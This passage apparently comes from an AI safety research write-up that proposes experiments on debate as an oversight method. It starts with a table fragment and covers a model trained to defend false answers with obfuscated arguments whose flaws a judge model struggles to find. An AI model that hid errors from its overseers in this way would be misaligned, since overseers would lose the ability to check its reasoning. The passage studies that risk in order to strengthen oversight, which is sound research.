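| Does a program always work? | He learns that it failed a secret test | They changed one line | Use a longer program with rarer failures |
| Does a proof establish its theorem? | He learns that the theorem is false | They altered one step | Use a longer proof with subtler errors |
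| What happens in a physics problem? | He sees the result of the real experiment | Experts read every step afterwards | Let Alice revise her argument |

Researchers can change the difficulty of the factoring questions without changing how Alice's argument looks. A computer can factor a 30-digit number in moments, so Bob can find the false claim by himself, but he cannot do this for a number the size of RSA-2048. The physics questions are closer to the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, and they would show whether Alice can build an obfuscated argument without a planted error.

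The experiment could go as follows:

1. Alice defends the wrong answer with a tree of ten levels, splitting every claim into two. Researchers first instruct her to do this and later train her to win.
2. Before the debate, researchers ask one copy of Bob how sure he is that the conclusion is wrong. They keep the cases in which he is at least 95% sure and has good reasons.
3. At every split on the path to the flaw, they ask a new copy of Bob which subclaim is false.
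4. They repeat step 3 with ten times as much computing power for Bob, and then with a hundred times as much.
5. They run ordinary recursive debate, prover-estimator debate and FBS debate on the same questions, along with honest arguments of similar length.

Step 3 measures how much better Bob does than guessing. If he picks the false subclaim 60% of the time, he reaches a single flaw in a ten-level tree about once in 165 debates, compared with once in 1,024 by guessing. At 90%, he reaches it in about one debate in three. About 200 splits, each from a different argument, would usually be enough to tell a 60% success rate from guessing. Step 4 tests the reply to Barnes, because Bob should be able to overcome weak obfuscation when he can work longer.

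Researchers could also test whether judges can recognise arguments in which a flaw would stay hidden. They would plant one error at a random place in each of many copies of an argument and measure how often Bob finds it. A judge who has seen only the original would predict that rate. The right prediction is probably close to 100% for the proof that the primality test works, and it is close to zero for a search through ranges of factors. If judges who practised on mathematics and code could also make good predictions about physics, this would support Barnes's suggestion and make the kind of protocol she hoped for feasible.

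Alice and Bob should be copies of the same model, and researchers should repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. Larger models write arguments that are harder to criticise, but they are also better at criticising, so the results for one size may not hold for another.
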